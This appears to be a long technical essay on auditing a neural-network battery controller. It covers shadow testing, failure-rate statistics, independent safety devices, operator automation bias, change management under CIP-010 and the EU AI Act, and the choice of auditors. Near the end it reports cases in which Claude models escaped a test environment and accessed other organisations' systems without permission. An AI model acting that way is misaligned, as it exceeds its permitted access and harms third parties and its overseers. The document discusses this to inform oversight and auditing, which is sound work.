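In shadow running, the neural network receives live data, and the utility records the settings the network produces but does not apply them. This tests the network on current customers and on real data feeds, with their gaps and late readings, at no risk to the line.

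The weakness of this test is that the network's orders are never carried out. Suppose the existing controller always leaves the battery 60% charged at five o'clock. The shadow network receives that reading every day and responds sensibly, although its own orders would have emptied the battery by four. Testers can instead calculate the charge that the network's orders would have left and give it that figure. This works for one battery because the district's demand does not depend on the battery. It works less well for a controller that would change flows across a region, because testers then have to simulate those changes.

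The season matters as much as the length of the trial. A trial from October to mid-January could produce 30,000 settings, none of them from a hot evening. For a line at risk in summer, the utility should keep the network in shadow mode through a summer, and longer if the summer is mild.

### Limited live use

Live use is the first test in which the network's settings change the flow on the line, so the utility should begin where the worst error is tolerable. If a fixed cap limits the battery to 5 MW in either direction, no setting can overload the line while demand is below 95 MW. The utility could start in a mild season with operators approving each setting, then raise the cap and the autonomy level in steps. It needs a written condition at each step for returning to the previous one. It also needs the old controller ready for hot evenings, because when demand is 112 MW, a 5 MW discharge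 still leaves 107 MW on the line.

Success under the power cap is weak evidence of how the system will perform in full use. A battery limited to 5 MW empties at a quarter of its full speed, so a tendency to drain it too early may only appear once the cap is removed. Staff may also watch a trial more closely than they will the same system two years later. A trial at one site also doesn't show how fifty batteries controlled by the same neural network would behave together.

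### How many clean decisions are enough

The number of clean decisions that a test needs follows from the rule of thumb used earlier for failure-free records, known as the rule of three. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in a fraction *p* of its decisions, and that the errors are independent. The chance of seeing *n* clean decisions in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*),

which is about 5% when *np* = 3. That gives the upper limit of about 3/*n* on *p*, with 95% confidence.

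The table applies the rule to the battery, which receives 288 settings a day. The last three rows use the target of one overload in 100 years.

| What the auditor wants to show | Clean decisions needed | Time on one battery |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 10,000 | 30,000 | 104 days |
| Target met, with a separate device that misses 1 dangerous order in 1,000 | 31,500 | 109 days |
| Target met, with operators who catch 90% of errors | 3.15 million | 30 years |
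| Target met, with no check on the network | 31.5 million | 300 years |

The last row is why testing alone cannot justify letting the network run without a proof or a separate safety device.

Testing can be shortened, but each shortcut weakens the evidence. A simulator that handles 1,000 decisions a second would get through 31.5 million in under nine hours, but the result would depend on the simulator, and nobody can be sure to one part in 10 million that a simulator is right. Fifty batteries would collect 300 years of decisions in six years, but they would go through the same heatwaves, and a fault in the network could affect all of them before the six years ended.

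Even 104 days is an optimistic estimate, because five-minute settings are not independent. Twelve settings during an hour of steady demand are closer to one trial than to twelve. If only hot evenings test the network and there are ten a year, it would take 300 such evenings without a failure, or 30 years, to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of them.

The rule also applies only if the first test has no failures. One failure among 30,000 decisions raises the upper limit to about 1 in 6,300. A vendor who discards that run and repeats the test until one has no failures has shown nothing about the failure rate. Small tests show little even when there are no failures. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that the organisers of the first competition assessed the finalists on ten secret scenarios. A controller that survived all ten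 could still have had a true failure rate of 26%.

### What an average score hides

Most test reports give an average, which can hide the failures that matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 language models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants, their average fell to 85.8%. With several tries allowed, the same five could solve every group, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

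Error rates on the exam are higher than in everyday use because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The method is still a good way to test a control-room assistant. The auditor can ask each question several times in different words, and pass the assistant on that question only if every answer is right. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an assistant gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a 20-step switching plan will have no errors only 54% of the time.

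The battery network always gives the same output for the same input, so repeating an input is pointless, but testing slightly different inputs is useful. If the network discharges the battery at a demand of 111.9 MW and charges it at 112.1 MW, something is wrong, even if its average performance over a thousand test days looks excellent.

In the competition, surviving 98.43% of the time would mean a blackout in about one scenario in 32, if collapses came halfway through the 28 days on average. Combined scores are even harder to interpret. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 184 of 208 scenarios in the validation phase and 189 in the final, yet its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39. The score also counts operating costs and use of renewable energy, and the team has not found the cause of the drop. An audit report should list the number of failures, the worst failure and the results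 for the most heavily loaded days separately.

### Safety limits and fallback controllers

An independent safety limit for the battery can be very simple. It reads demand from its own meter and replaces any order that would put too much power on the line. With a 5 MW margin for meter error, it would require a discharge of at least 17 MW when demand is 112 MW.

With such a device, the auditor has to show 109 days of clean decisions by the network instead of 300 years. The auditor tests the device separately, by sending it dangerous orders on a test bench. If it blocks 3,000 in a row, its miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and at one order every ten seconds the test takes little more than eight hours. The orders have to vary, because repeating one order 3,000 times amounts to a single trial. Each result has 95% confidence, so the auditor can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The bench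 test does not measure wear, so the utility must repeat it regularly.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues' work suggests that a check can make an otherwise harmful component useful. An optimisation program in their controller completed only 70 of 764 runs when it worked alone, fewer than the 152 completed when no action was taken. The full controller, which simulates the program's proposals before using them, completed 706. Other parts of the controller contributed too, but without the optimisation program the total fell to 631. The controller does not check one kind of action, disconnecting the lines that keep attacks away, and the researchers acknowledge that this may sometimes be unsafe. An auditor should look for exceptions like this in any safety scheme.

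Two mistakes in designing such a device are to let it share a meter with the network and to assume that switching off the battery is safe. If the device disconnects the battery when demand is 112 MW, the line carries all 112 MW. The battery therefore needs a fallback controller, such as a fixed rule that makes it supply any demand above 95 MW. That rule works only if the battery still has charge, so the safety limit should also stop the network from using the last of the charge. Supplying the 17 MW excess in this example for two hours would take 34 MWh.

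A working device can also hide a failing network. If it normally blocks ten orders a year and then blocks ten in a week, the line stays safe, so people may not notice the failure. The device should record every intervention and alert someone when interventions become frequent. Technicians may bypass it during maintenance and forget to reconnect it, so the auditor should test it as installed.

With fifty identical devices, common failures are again a risk. If they all reacted to the same false signal by disconnecting batteries discharging at full power, the grid would lose 1,000 MW at once. A vendor that supplies all fifty should stagger their responses or have them use the fallback rule instead of disconnecting the batteries.

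### Testing the operators

At autonomy levels 1 to 3, the system is only as safe as its operator, so the auditor should test operators as seriously as any device. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

Studies in control rooms are few and small. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested TenneT's GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Nobody failed any of the 11 tasks, though some needed help. Three operators rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and its workload at zero, but the researchers had picked two of the three for doing well on the tasks. Average trust among the eight was 69 out of 100. Viebahn and colleagues note that the tool never gave poor advice during the test, so the results don't show whether operators would catch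 its mistakes.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a more thorough test for a neural network that advises on equipment failures. The researchers measure how long operators take, how many changes they make and how far the grid ends up outside its limits. They also record heart rate as a sign of mental effort and ask about trust. An auditor could use most of these measures, but the published trial had only one participant.

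Medicine has better numbers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

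Control-room staff may do better or worse than the radiologists. They have other instruments to consult, but often less time, and a tool that is wrong far less than 30% of the time gives them less reason to doubt it. If they only matched the very experienced radiologists, they would miss more than half of the battery network's dangerous errors. That would mean nearly six overloads a year, compared with about one if they caught 90% of the errors.

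Measuring the real catch rate requires a training simulator and some deliberately wrong advice. If operators reject 30 wrong settings out of 30, the rule of three supports a catch rate of at least 90%. If they reject 27, the observed catch rate is 90%, but the true miss rate could be as high as 24%. The wrong settings should be rare and unannounced, because operators who expect a trick will look harder than they do at work. Testing each member of every shift a few times also shows more than testing one alert person 30 times.

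To find out whether the advice itself causes the errors, the auditor can borrow a design from *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which describes an experiment in which 150 laypeople judged defendants' guilt. Some operators write down their own setting before they see the network's, and others see the network's first. If the second group misses many more errors, the utility should change the screen so that operators enter their own setting before they see the network's.

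An operator can refuse bad advice only if there is time to check it. If checking a battery setting properly takes two minutes, checking all 288 in a day takes 9.6 hours, and the same people must also run the grid. The auditor should time the checks on a busy day. A wrong setting would do the most damage during a major disturbance, and *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that such a disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms.

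Operators need information as much as time. An operator who sees only the network's demand reading and its proposed setting cannot detect a faulty meter. The auditor can give an operator a wrong setting in the simulator and ask which instrument would reveal the error. If none would, the operator's approval adds no safety, and the utility should install a second meter or stop counting the approval as a check. Operators also need practice at doing the job themselves. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some critical tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in their career, yet must still be competent at them. Running the battery by hand in a heatwave could become one of these tasks.

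An operator's authority to refuse the network's advice is harder to see in a test. The auditor should read the written rules and then look at what happened after past refusals, including whether managers demanded explanations only when operators rejected the advice. Private interviews help, because few people will criticise a manager's favourite system in front of the manager. Cassiadoro and colleagues list manual control among the things staff require before they accept a new tool. The auditor can test this by asking the operator on duty, without warning, to take manual control of the battery. This is safe on a cool night with demand below 80 MW, when no setting can overload the line. An operator who first has to telephone the vendor or wake a manager does not have the authority to refuse.

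## Keeping the audit valid when the system changes

An audit of the battery network covers one version of it, on one grid, under the conditions the auditor examined. All of these can change soon after the audit. The vendor may retrain the network on newer data, or replace it over the internet without telling anyone. The grid may gain new equipment, summers may get hotter, and a manager may let the network act with less supervision.

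When ordinary control software changes, engineers can read the differences between the two versions and usually work out what they affect. Retraining a neural network, however, can alter every number in it, and nobody can tell from those numbers which of its commands will differ. A network can also become unsafe without changing, through drift, which occurs when its inputs, or the relation between the inputs and the right answer, move away from those in the training data.

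Suppose a 10 MW data centre connects to the line at a point that the district's demand meter does not cover. The meter reads 95 MW, well within the range the auditor approved. The toy network from the earlier proof sets a discharge of 2.2 MW, so the line carries 102.8 MW. Every input looks normal, but the equation used in the proof no longer describes the line because it omits the data centre's load.

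A change to one AI system can also disrupt another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one program's risk scores feed several others. An update makes the scores more accurate, but the other programs now receive inputs outside the range on which their makers validated them. An improved demand forecast could cause the same problem for the battery network.

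### What CIP-010 counts as a change

CIP-010, the American grid standard on changes to computer systems, requires companies to keep a baseline for the systems it protects. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines*, the baseline lists the operating system or firmware, the installed software, the open network ports and the security patches. Companies must authorise and document any departure from the baseline, and check that the change has not weakened their security controls.

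A vendor's model update may change none of the four items. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, nothing on the utility's computers changes. If it runs locally, the utility may have listed the control program but treated the file of model weights as data. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* adds that an employee may connect an approved tool to a new data source without the change going through the utility's approval process.

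Even a record of the trained numbers can miss a dangerous change. The toy network receives demand on a scale where 0 means 70 MW and 1 means 115 MW. Suppose an update to the surrounding code made 1 mean 130 MW but left the network unchanged. A demand of 115 MW would then reach the network as a number below 1, and the network would order only 10 MW, leaving the line to carry 105 MW.

A newer standard, CIP-015-1, requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks and adds a baseline of normal behaviour. This could reveal a controller that had begun to contact an unknown server, but probably not a bad battery setting, because an order to charge looks much like an order to discharge. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of a successor to the present standard for managing changes, dates from April 2024, so auditors should check which version applies to the period they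 are examining.

### What the AI Act counts as a change

The EU's AI Act classifies changes by their effect rather than by a list of components. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already in use that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. CERRE notes that, under general EU product guidance, the provider need not retest aspects that the change did not affect.

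The battery's new assessment would again be a self-assessment, so the vendor would decide both whether its change was substantial and whether the changed network passed.

The Act lets a provider assess future changes in advance, including changes to a system that keeps learning, but the provider must list them in the instructions for use. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that listed "periodic retraining to maintain performance" could try to cover almost any later change. A useful plan would specify the kind of data, the size of the network and the tests that each new version must pass.

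CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples, as European regulators have done for medical software. Apple, Microsoft and other companies gave support or input to the paper's series, and they would gain from rules that allow routine updates. Clear examples would also help auditors.

The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, they must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. These provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. The requirements that an electricity provider would check its system against start to apply 16 months later.

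Under the amended AI Act, providers must keep the automatic logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That is too short for a battery whose difficult days all come in summer, because a provider could delete July's logs in January, before anyone had compared them with the next July's. At 200 bytes per setting, a full year of the battery's records would take up about 21 megabytes, so storage cost is no reason to delete them.

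### Which failures reach the authorities

Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general deadline of 15 days, but ten for a death and two for an infrastructure disruption. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says utilities and other deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours. It treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available. The loss of a large transformer might qualify on that ground, but a four-hour blackout would not.

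The draft's exemption for electricity, which limits AI incident reports to violations of fundamental rights, is broader than the Act's wording. The Act limits the reporting duty only for *providers* who are subject to equivalent reporting laws, and the company that sold the battery network may not be subject to any. Read literally, the Act would still require that vendor to report a burnt-out transformer. The final guidance should settle this, because only the vendor could recognise the same fault across fifty sites.

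Neither reading requires anyone to report a near miss, such as a week in which the safety device blocked ten dangerous orders. Near misses are the best early sign of drift, so a utility's contract should require the vendor to report them to all its customers.

### Recording the version and watching its inputs

The audit report should identify exactly what the auditor examined. A file can be identified by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash. The controller can recalculate the hash at every start and reject any file the utility has not approved. The hash should cover the scaling, the settings and the surrounding code as well as the trained numbers.

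A utility cannot do this with a model on a vendor's servers. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change, and the utility can send the same test inputs every night. If the battery network's outputs differ from the previous night's, something has changed. A language model's wording varies even when the model hasn't changed, so the utility has to track the share of correct answers instead. For language-model assistants, Ampyx Cyber also asks whether utilities log prompts, permission changes and uses of other software well enough to reconstruct an incident.

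The report should state the approved range of every input, and the controller should raise an alarm before a reading reaches the limit of its range. Combinations of inputs also need checking. Demand of 110 MW and a temperature of 5°C may each be normal, but the combination is new if high demand in the training data always came with heat. A program can count how many past records are close to the current one and alert staff when there are none. To detect the unmetered data centre, the program should also compare the measured flow on the line with demand minus the battery's output. A lasting gap of 10 MW would show that something had changed outside the network.

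The auditor and the utility should also agree on which changes require new audit work, before a vendor has a particular update to defend. The table gives a possible scheme for the battery.

| Change | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the network and its settings alone | A comparison of orders on fixed test inputs |
| Retraining on the same kind of data | All proofs, the replay of past data and a period of shadow running |
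| New meter, or new equipment on the line | The proofs with a corrected equation, and the hardware test |
| Inputs outside the approved range, or a forecast of them | The proofs and simulations over a wider range |
| New type of network, new purpose or higher autonomy level | The full audit |

Finally, the utility should keep the previous network with its code and settings, and practise restoring them together, because an old file may not work with a newer control program. After an accident, staff should copy the failed version and its logs before they restore anything. Under the Act, a provider investigating a reported incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later study of the causes. The older version may be unsafe if conditions have changed since its audit, in which case the fixed fallback rule is the better choice.

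### Three changes to the battery

Suppose retraining changes one number in the toy network, so that *h*₁ becomes max(0, 2*d* − 1.2). The highest flow rises from 95 to 99 MW, and the network still passes the basic proof. The original network also passed a second proof, which allows for a 5 MW meter error, with a highest flow of 99.4 MW. The retrained network fails the second proof because its flow can reach 103.4 MW, but an auditor who repeated only the basic proof would have approved it.

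The new version also starts without a record. With a separate safety device, the owner needed 109 days of error-free decisions to show that the network met its target. If a vendor retrains every month, each version makes only about 8,640 decisions, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 2,880 when the target is 1 in 10,500. The vendor should retrain less often or rely on proof. Each new version should also be compared with the one the auditor first examined. Ten updates that each cut the discharge at 112 MW by half a megawatt would each look harmless compared with the previous version, but together they would cut it by 5 MW.

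If fifty owners use the network, the vendor should update one battery first and then the others in small groups, so that a bad version cannot reach them all in one night.

If the highest demand on record is 98 MW, a summer peak 20% higher would be 117.6 MW. That is outside the proved range of 70 to 115 MW and only 2.4 MW below the point where no setting can protect the line. The toy network would request 22.3 MW from the battery, which would deliver its maximum of 20 MW, leaving 97.6 MW on the line. A proof extended to 120 MW would cover this case.

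The battery's charge is the bigger problem. If demand rose by 20% at every hour, it would exceed 100 MW whenever it used to exceed 83.3 MW. Suppose demand stays above 100 MW for six hours and averages 109 MW. The battery would have to supply 54 MWh, so one that stores 40 MWh would be empty before the evening is over. Replaying the old records could not have revealed this, so the auditor should simulate the whole evening and not just its peak.

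The utility should use a forecast to decide when to start a re-audit, because a re-audit takes weeks and a heatwave may arrive with a few days' warning. The trigger could be a spring forecast of demand above 110 MW. If the auditor has not finished when demand passes 115 MW, the utility should switch to the fallback rule.

A utility that used to send each setting only after an operator approved it might start sending it after two minutes unless an operator cancels it. The network, its code and its inputs stay the same, so the hash still matches and a check against the CIP-010 baseline might show no change. The risk can still rise sharply. If one setting in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, operators who examined every setting and caught 90% of the errors would let through about one overload a year. If they now examine only a quarter of the settings in time, they catch 22.5% of the errors and let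 through about eight overloads a year.

When settings needed approval, a broken screen stopped them, but now it lets them all through. The auditor should test this by cutting the connection.

The Act requires human oversight to match a system's autonomy, and CERRE lists changes to oversight among those that can affect compliance. If the battery network is high-risk, the move is therefore probably a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it. On the scale proposed earlier, the move also calls for an independent audit and either a proof or a separate safety limit. The utility can go back to approval only if it keeps enough trained staff on shift to give it.

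### Continuous checks and periodic audits

A fault that starts at a random time between yearly audits will run for six months on average before the next audit, long enough to affect about 52,560 battery settings. An automatic check could catch it within minutes. Eric Swidey, writing in Utility Dive, argues that traditional audits are too slow for AI, because a vendor may have retrained a model three times before an auditor examines one of its decisions. His example is a security tool that reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts and leaves no explanation for the other 9,500. He wants a record of every decision as it happens, a separate system that challenges each decision, and logs that nobody can alter.

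Swidey's company sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, and his article cites no case in which a utility failed an audit for this reason. His advice on records is still sound, and a utility can follow much of it without a special product. If the utility keeps every version of the battery network and every input, an auditor can rerun any past order exactly and check whether it was safe, even though the rerun won't explain why training produced the network's weights.

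The separate challenger is less convincing if it is another AI trained on similar data, since both may make the same mistake. The battery's independent safety limit already does this job with a fixed rule. Ampyx Cyber, which sells advice on utilities' existing controls, holds that those controls and existing staff matter more than any new product, which is nearly the opposite of Swidey's view.

Automatic checks also need thresholds, and small changes are hard to detect. If the safety device normally blocks ten orders a year, an alarm set to go off at four blocked orders in a month would do so by chance about once in eight years. It would have a 97% chance of detecting a tenfold rise in errors within a month, but would take 11 months on average to detect a doubling. These figures assume errors are independent and spread evenly over the year. Since most would come in summer, the utility would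 need a higher threshold for July than for March.

A check also finds only what somebody programmed it to look for, and it can fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarms did in 2003. A person on site may discover that technicians have bypassed the safety device, that operators have stopped reading the settings, or that nobody wrote a rule about the battery's charge. The battery therefore needs both continuous checks and a yearly audit, preferably in spring so the utility can correct faults before the hot weather.

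Part of that audit should test the checks themselves. The auditor can load a slightly altered network file on a test bench and feed the controller a demand reading of 125 MW. If no alarm sounds, a year without alarms is no evidence that the network stayed within its approved limits.

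## Choosing the auditor and acting on the findings

A yearly audit of the battery needs somebody who understands both neural networks and power equipment, has access to the vendor's files and the utility's logs, and loses nothing by reporting a fault. No obvious candidate meets all these conditions. The audit also achieves little unless somebody can make the utility act on the result.

### Who could do the audit

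| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Cost | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's own audit staff | Know the site, but often not neural networks | Weak, because their employer bought the system | Mostly salaries | Good at large utilities, poor at small ones |
| The vendor | Knows the network best and the site least | None | Usually part of the price | One team can serve every customer |
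| A paid independent firm | Varies, and may require several specialists | Moderate, because the client pays | $50,000 a year in the earlier example | Small, but grows with demand |
| A notified body | Strong on product safety and documentation | Protected by law, though the vendor pays | Set by contract | None for most grid AI under the AI Act |
| The regulator's inspectors | Strong on grid rules, weaker on AI | Strongest | Paid by the public or through a levy | Limited by staff numbers |

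The vendor has to contribute, because it holds the training records and can most easily produce a proof. But a utility that relies on the vendor's word takes a risk. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes a company that handed most of its compliance work to a contractor and never checked it. At another company, a contractor failed to keep the firewall rules up to date, which left unnecessary connections open. Some vendors had also told customers that their cloud services complied with the CIP standards, when the services met one requirement on physical access and failed several others. The utilities were in violation, because NERC's rules hold the registered company solely responsible for work it delegates.

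An audit firm has a reason to please whoever hires it. Suppose each firm has a 30% chance of missing a particular fault, independently of the others. A vendor that quietly hires three firms and shows customers only the best report raises its chance of a clean report from 30% to 66%. A regulator can prevent this by making auditors register every engagement before they start work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes further safeguards for audits of AI developers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, and anyone moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction, would first have to wait. A body modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States would inspect the auditors. If such a body rechecked one battery audit in five at random, there would be an 89% chance of it rechecking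 at least one audit from an auditor that had passed ten faulty systems.

Inspectors employed by the regulator avoid the payment problem, but there are few of them. More than 260 compliance staff from NERC and its six regional entities attended their 2025 workshop, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025), and not all of them are auditors. The regional entity for the West alone oversees 480 American companies and expected to add about 150 owners of smaller solar, wind and battery plants in May 2026, according to WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). Auditing all 630 every three years would mean about four audits a week, and examining neural networks would add to that work.

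For the battery, it makes sense to divide the work. The vendor supplies the proof, and the utility's staff run the routine checks. The regulator picks an independent firm from an approved list to do the yearly audit, and the regulator's inspectors repeat a sample of those audits. The utility can pay through a levy, so that the firm does not depend on the utility's goodwill for its next job.

### What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

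| Access | What the auditor can conclude about the battery | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The network gave no dangerous order on the inputs tried | Its behaviour on other inputs, or the version running on site |
| Documents and logs as well | The vendor tested it on hot days, and the utility followed its procedures, as far as the records show | Anything missing from the records |
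| The network file as well | No demand in the stated range makes the network overload the line, and the same file is on the controller | The meter, the wiring and the staff |

Brundage and colleagues set out a similar progression as four AI Assurance Levels in a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). They wrote the levels for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

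| Level | Typical access and duration | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Mostly outputs, plus some internal information, for a few weeks or months | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, records and staff, for months | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
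| 3: high | Full access over several years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous verification, including of the hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable, and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify products, and would gain from more auditing. Their account of what each level misses is still convincing, because it plays down what the cheaper audits can show.

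Full access costs less for the battery's control network than for a frontier model, which is huge and whose owner guards it closely. The battery network is a small file, and a verifier may need only minutes to produce a proof once the auditor has it. Running the network for months and studying its outputs would cost more and provide weaker evidence. A regulator should therefore insist on the file for small control networks, and accept weaker access only where the model is too large to verify anyway.

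Auditors need interviews as well as files and logs. A log may show that an operator acknowledged an alarm, but only the operator can explain that everyone on the shift acknowledges that alarm without reading it.

Models that run on a vendor's servers are the hardest to audit. FERC's staff observed that cloud providers often hide how their systems are configured and are unlikely to let a customer run active security tests. A utility that buys such a model may see only its outputs unless it negotiates for more access before signing.

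### Protecting trade secrets and grid data

Vendors worry that an auditor will leak their neural network to a competitor, and utilities worry that substation drawings and lists of network addresses will help an attacker. Both concerns are legitimate, but vendors and utilities can also use them as excuses to refuse requests they find awkward.

For the battery, the auditor could run the verification at the vendor's office, on a computer that the auditor brings and wipes before leaving. The auditor would choose the property and the range of demand, and take away only the result and the file's hash. At the battery site, the auditor would calculate the hash of the file on the controller. If the two hashes match, the proof covers the installed network, and neither the utility nor the auditor has kept a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for larger developers, such as letting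 a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

NERC's auditors collect evidence through the Secure Evidence Locker. Such a store is an attractive target because it holds information about many utilities' weaknesses in one place. In July 2024, NERC postponed updates to the related compliance software to improve the software's security. An auditor of the battery should leave grid data on the utility's own computers where possible and record which documents it examined.

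Keeping findings secret also has risks. FERC's anonymised lessons do not name the misleading cloud vendors, so another utility could buy the same service. For AI, a regulator could publish the product, version and type of fault once customers have had time to repair it, but withhold site names. If every owner had already replaced version 3.2 of a battery controller, an attacker would learn little from a report that it mishandles a frozen meter.

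### How NERC audits work

NERC's system is the best working model for electricity, although it does not test the quality of AI. Its rules have traditionally called for organisations that balance supply and demand or operate the transmission network to be audited at least every three years. Other companies' audits depend on the risk they pose. NERC has argued that fixed intervals are arbitrary and sometimes keep auditors from the most urgent risks. It asked FERC to let it base the timing on risk for balancing and transmission operators too, with at least 270 days' notice of each audit. FERC approved only part of that request, so a company should check the current rules.

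The battery audit needs a scheduled part and an unannounced one. Nine months' notice is reasonable for reviewing thousands of documents, but far too long for checking whether technicians have bypassed the battery's safety device.

Auditors begin with requests for data and follow up with calls and site visits. In the audits FERC led in 2025, staff interviewed managers and the people who did the work, watched them demonstrate their procedures and inspected equipment in the field. For some requirements, they examined only a sample. Between audits, companies certify their own compliance on subjects the regional entity chooses. For the 2025 monitoring year, WECC chose physical security, preparation for extreme weather and the changing mix of equipment on the grid.

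Under NERC's rules, each requirement has a risk factor of lower, medium or high, and each violation has a severity level that reflects how far the company fell short. The regional entity then judges whether the actual risk to the grid was minimal, moderate or serious. A company that repairs a minimal-risk violation usually pays nothing, and the same is true for some moderate-risk violations. Serious-risk violations normally lead to a notice of penalty, which goes to FERC. According to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025), a review of the simplified treatment of lower-risk cases found no problems.

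This leniency encourages companies to report their own mistakes, and they report many. Five of the CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). CIP-010 is among the standards that western companies most often report themselves for violating. An AI regulator could offer similar leniency to companies that report near misses.

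The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. Actual penalties are usually much lower. RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* reports a settlement in which Georgia Power will pay $175,000, about a ninth of the maximum for one violation lasting one day. One of the largest penalties was $10 million, which a utility that NERC did not name agreed to pay in 2019 for 127 cybersecurity violations. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept the details of individual CIP cases confidential, but they still name the company in cases under other standards.

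The process can also be slow. In 2025, WECC completed 45% of its new cases and 41% of its old ones, although the backlog across NERC's whole system fell by nearly half that year. If a finding about the battery waited a year for a decision, the network could send another 105,120 settings in that time. The duty to make the battery safe therefore has to start when the auditor finds the fault, without waiting for a decision on penalties.

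### Audits of AI developers

Utilities that use assistants based on large language models depend on developers they have no power to inspect, but outside audits of those developers are now beginning. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the American administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers in the accord: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and a board committee that receives the reports.

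Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The audits themselves may finish after the December deadline. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different examinations.

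A utility could still learn something from such an audit that it cannot find out for itself. The accord covers models that break into computer systems or use them in unintended ways. Anthropic has already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. A utility that plans to connect an AI agent to its network would want to know whether an outsider has checked the developer's controls against such behaviour.

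The developer's audit would not show whether the assistant gives sound advice about a switching plan, what the utility's settings allow the assistant to do, or whether operators check its answers. It might not cover the product the utility uses, if another vendor has added instructions and tools to the developer's model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system from an examination of one part. A utility would make this error if it accepted a developer's audit in place of an audit of its own control room.

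These audits are also irrelevant to the battery network, which is a small specialised program and probably comes from a different company. For an assistant, the utility should ask the developer which version the auditor examined, when and with what access, and whether the tests included the tools the assistant will have. None of the accord's four layers is a public report, so the utility may have to require the answers as a condition of purchase.

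### A usable report for the battery

An audit report should make clear to operators, managers and regulators what the utility may do with the system. The entries below are illustrative.

| Part of the report | Entry for the battery |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3.2 of the network, identified by its hash, with its scaling and control code; the controller, meters, safety device and operators at one site |
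| Access and payment | The network file, two years of logs and private interviews; paid for through the regulator's levy |
| Evidence | Proof for demand of 70–115 MW with meter errors up to 5 MW; replay of a summer not used in training; 109 days of shadow running; 3,000 varied dangerous orders sent to the safety device |
| Not examined | The vendor's offices; two weeks of missing logs |
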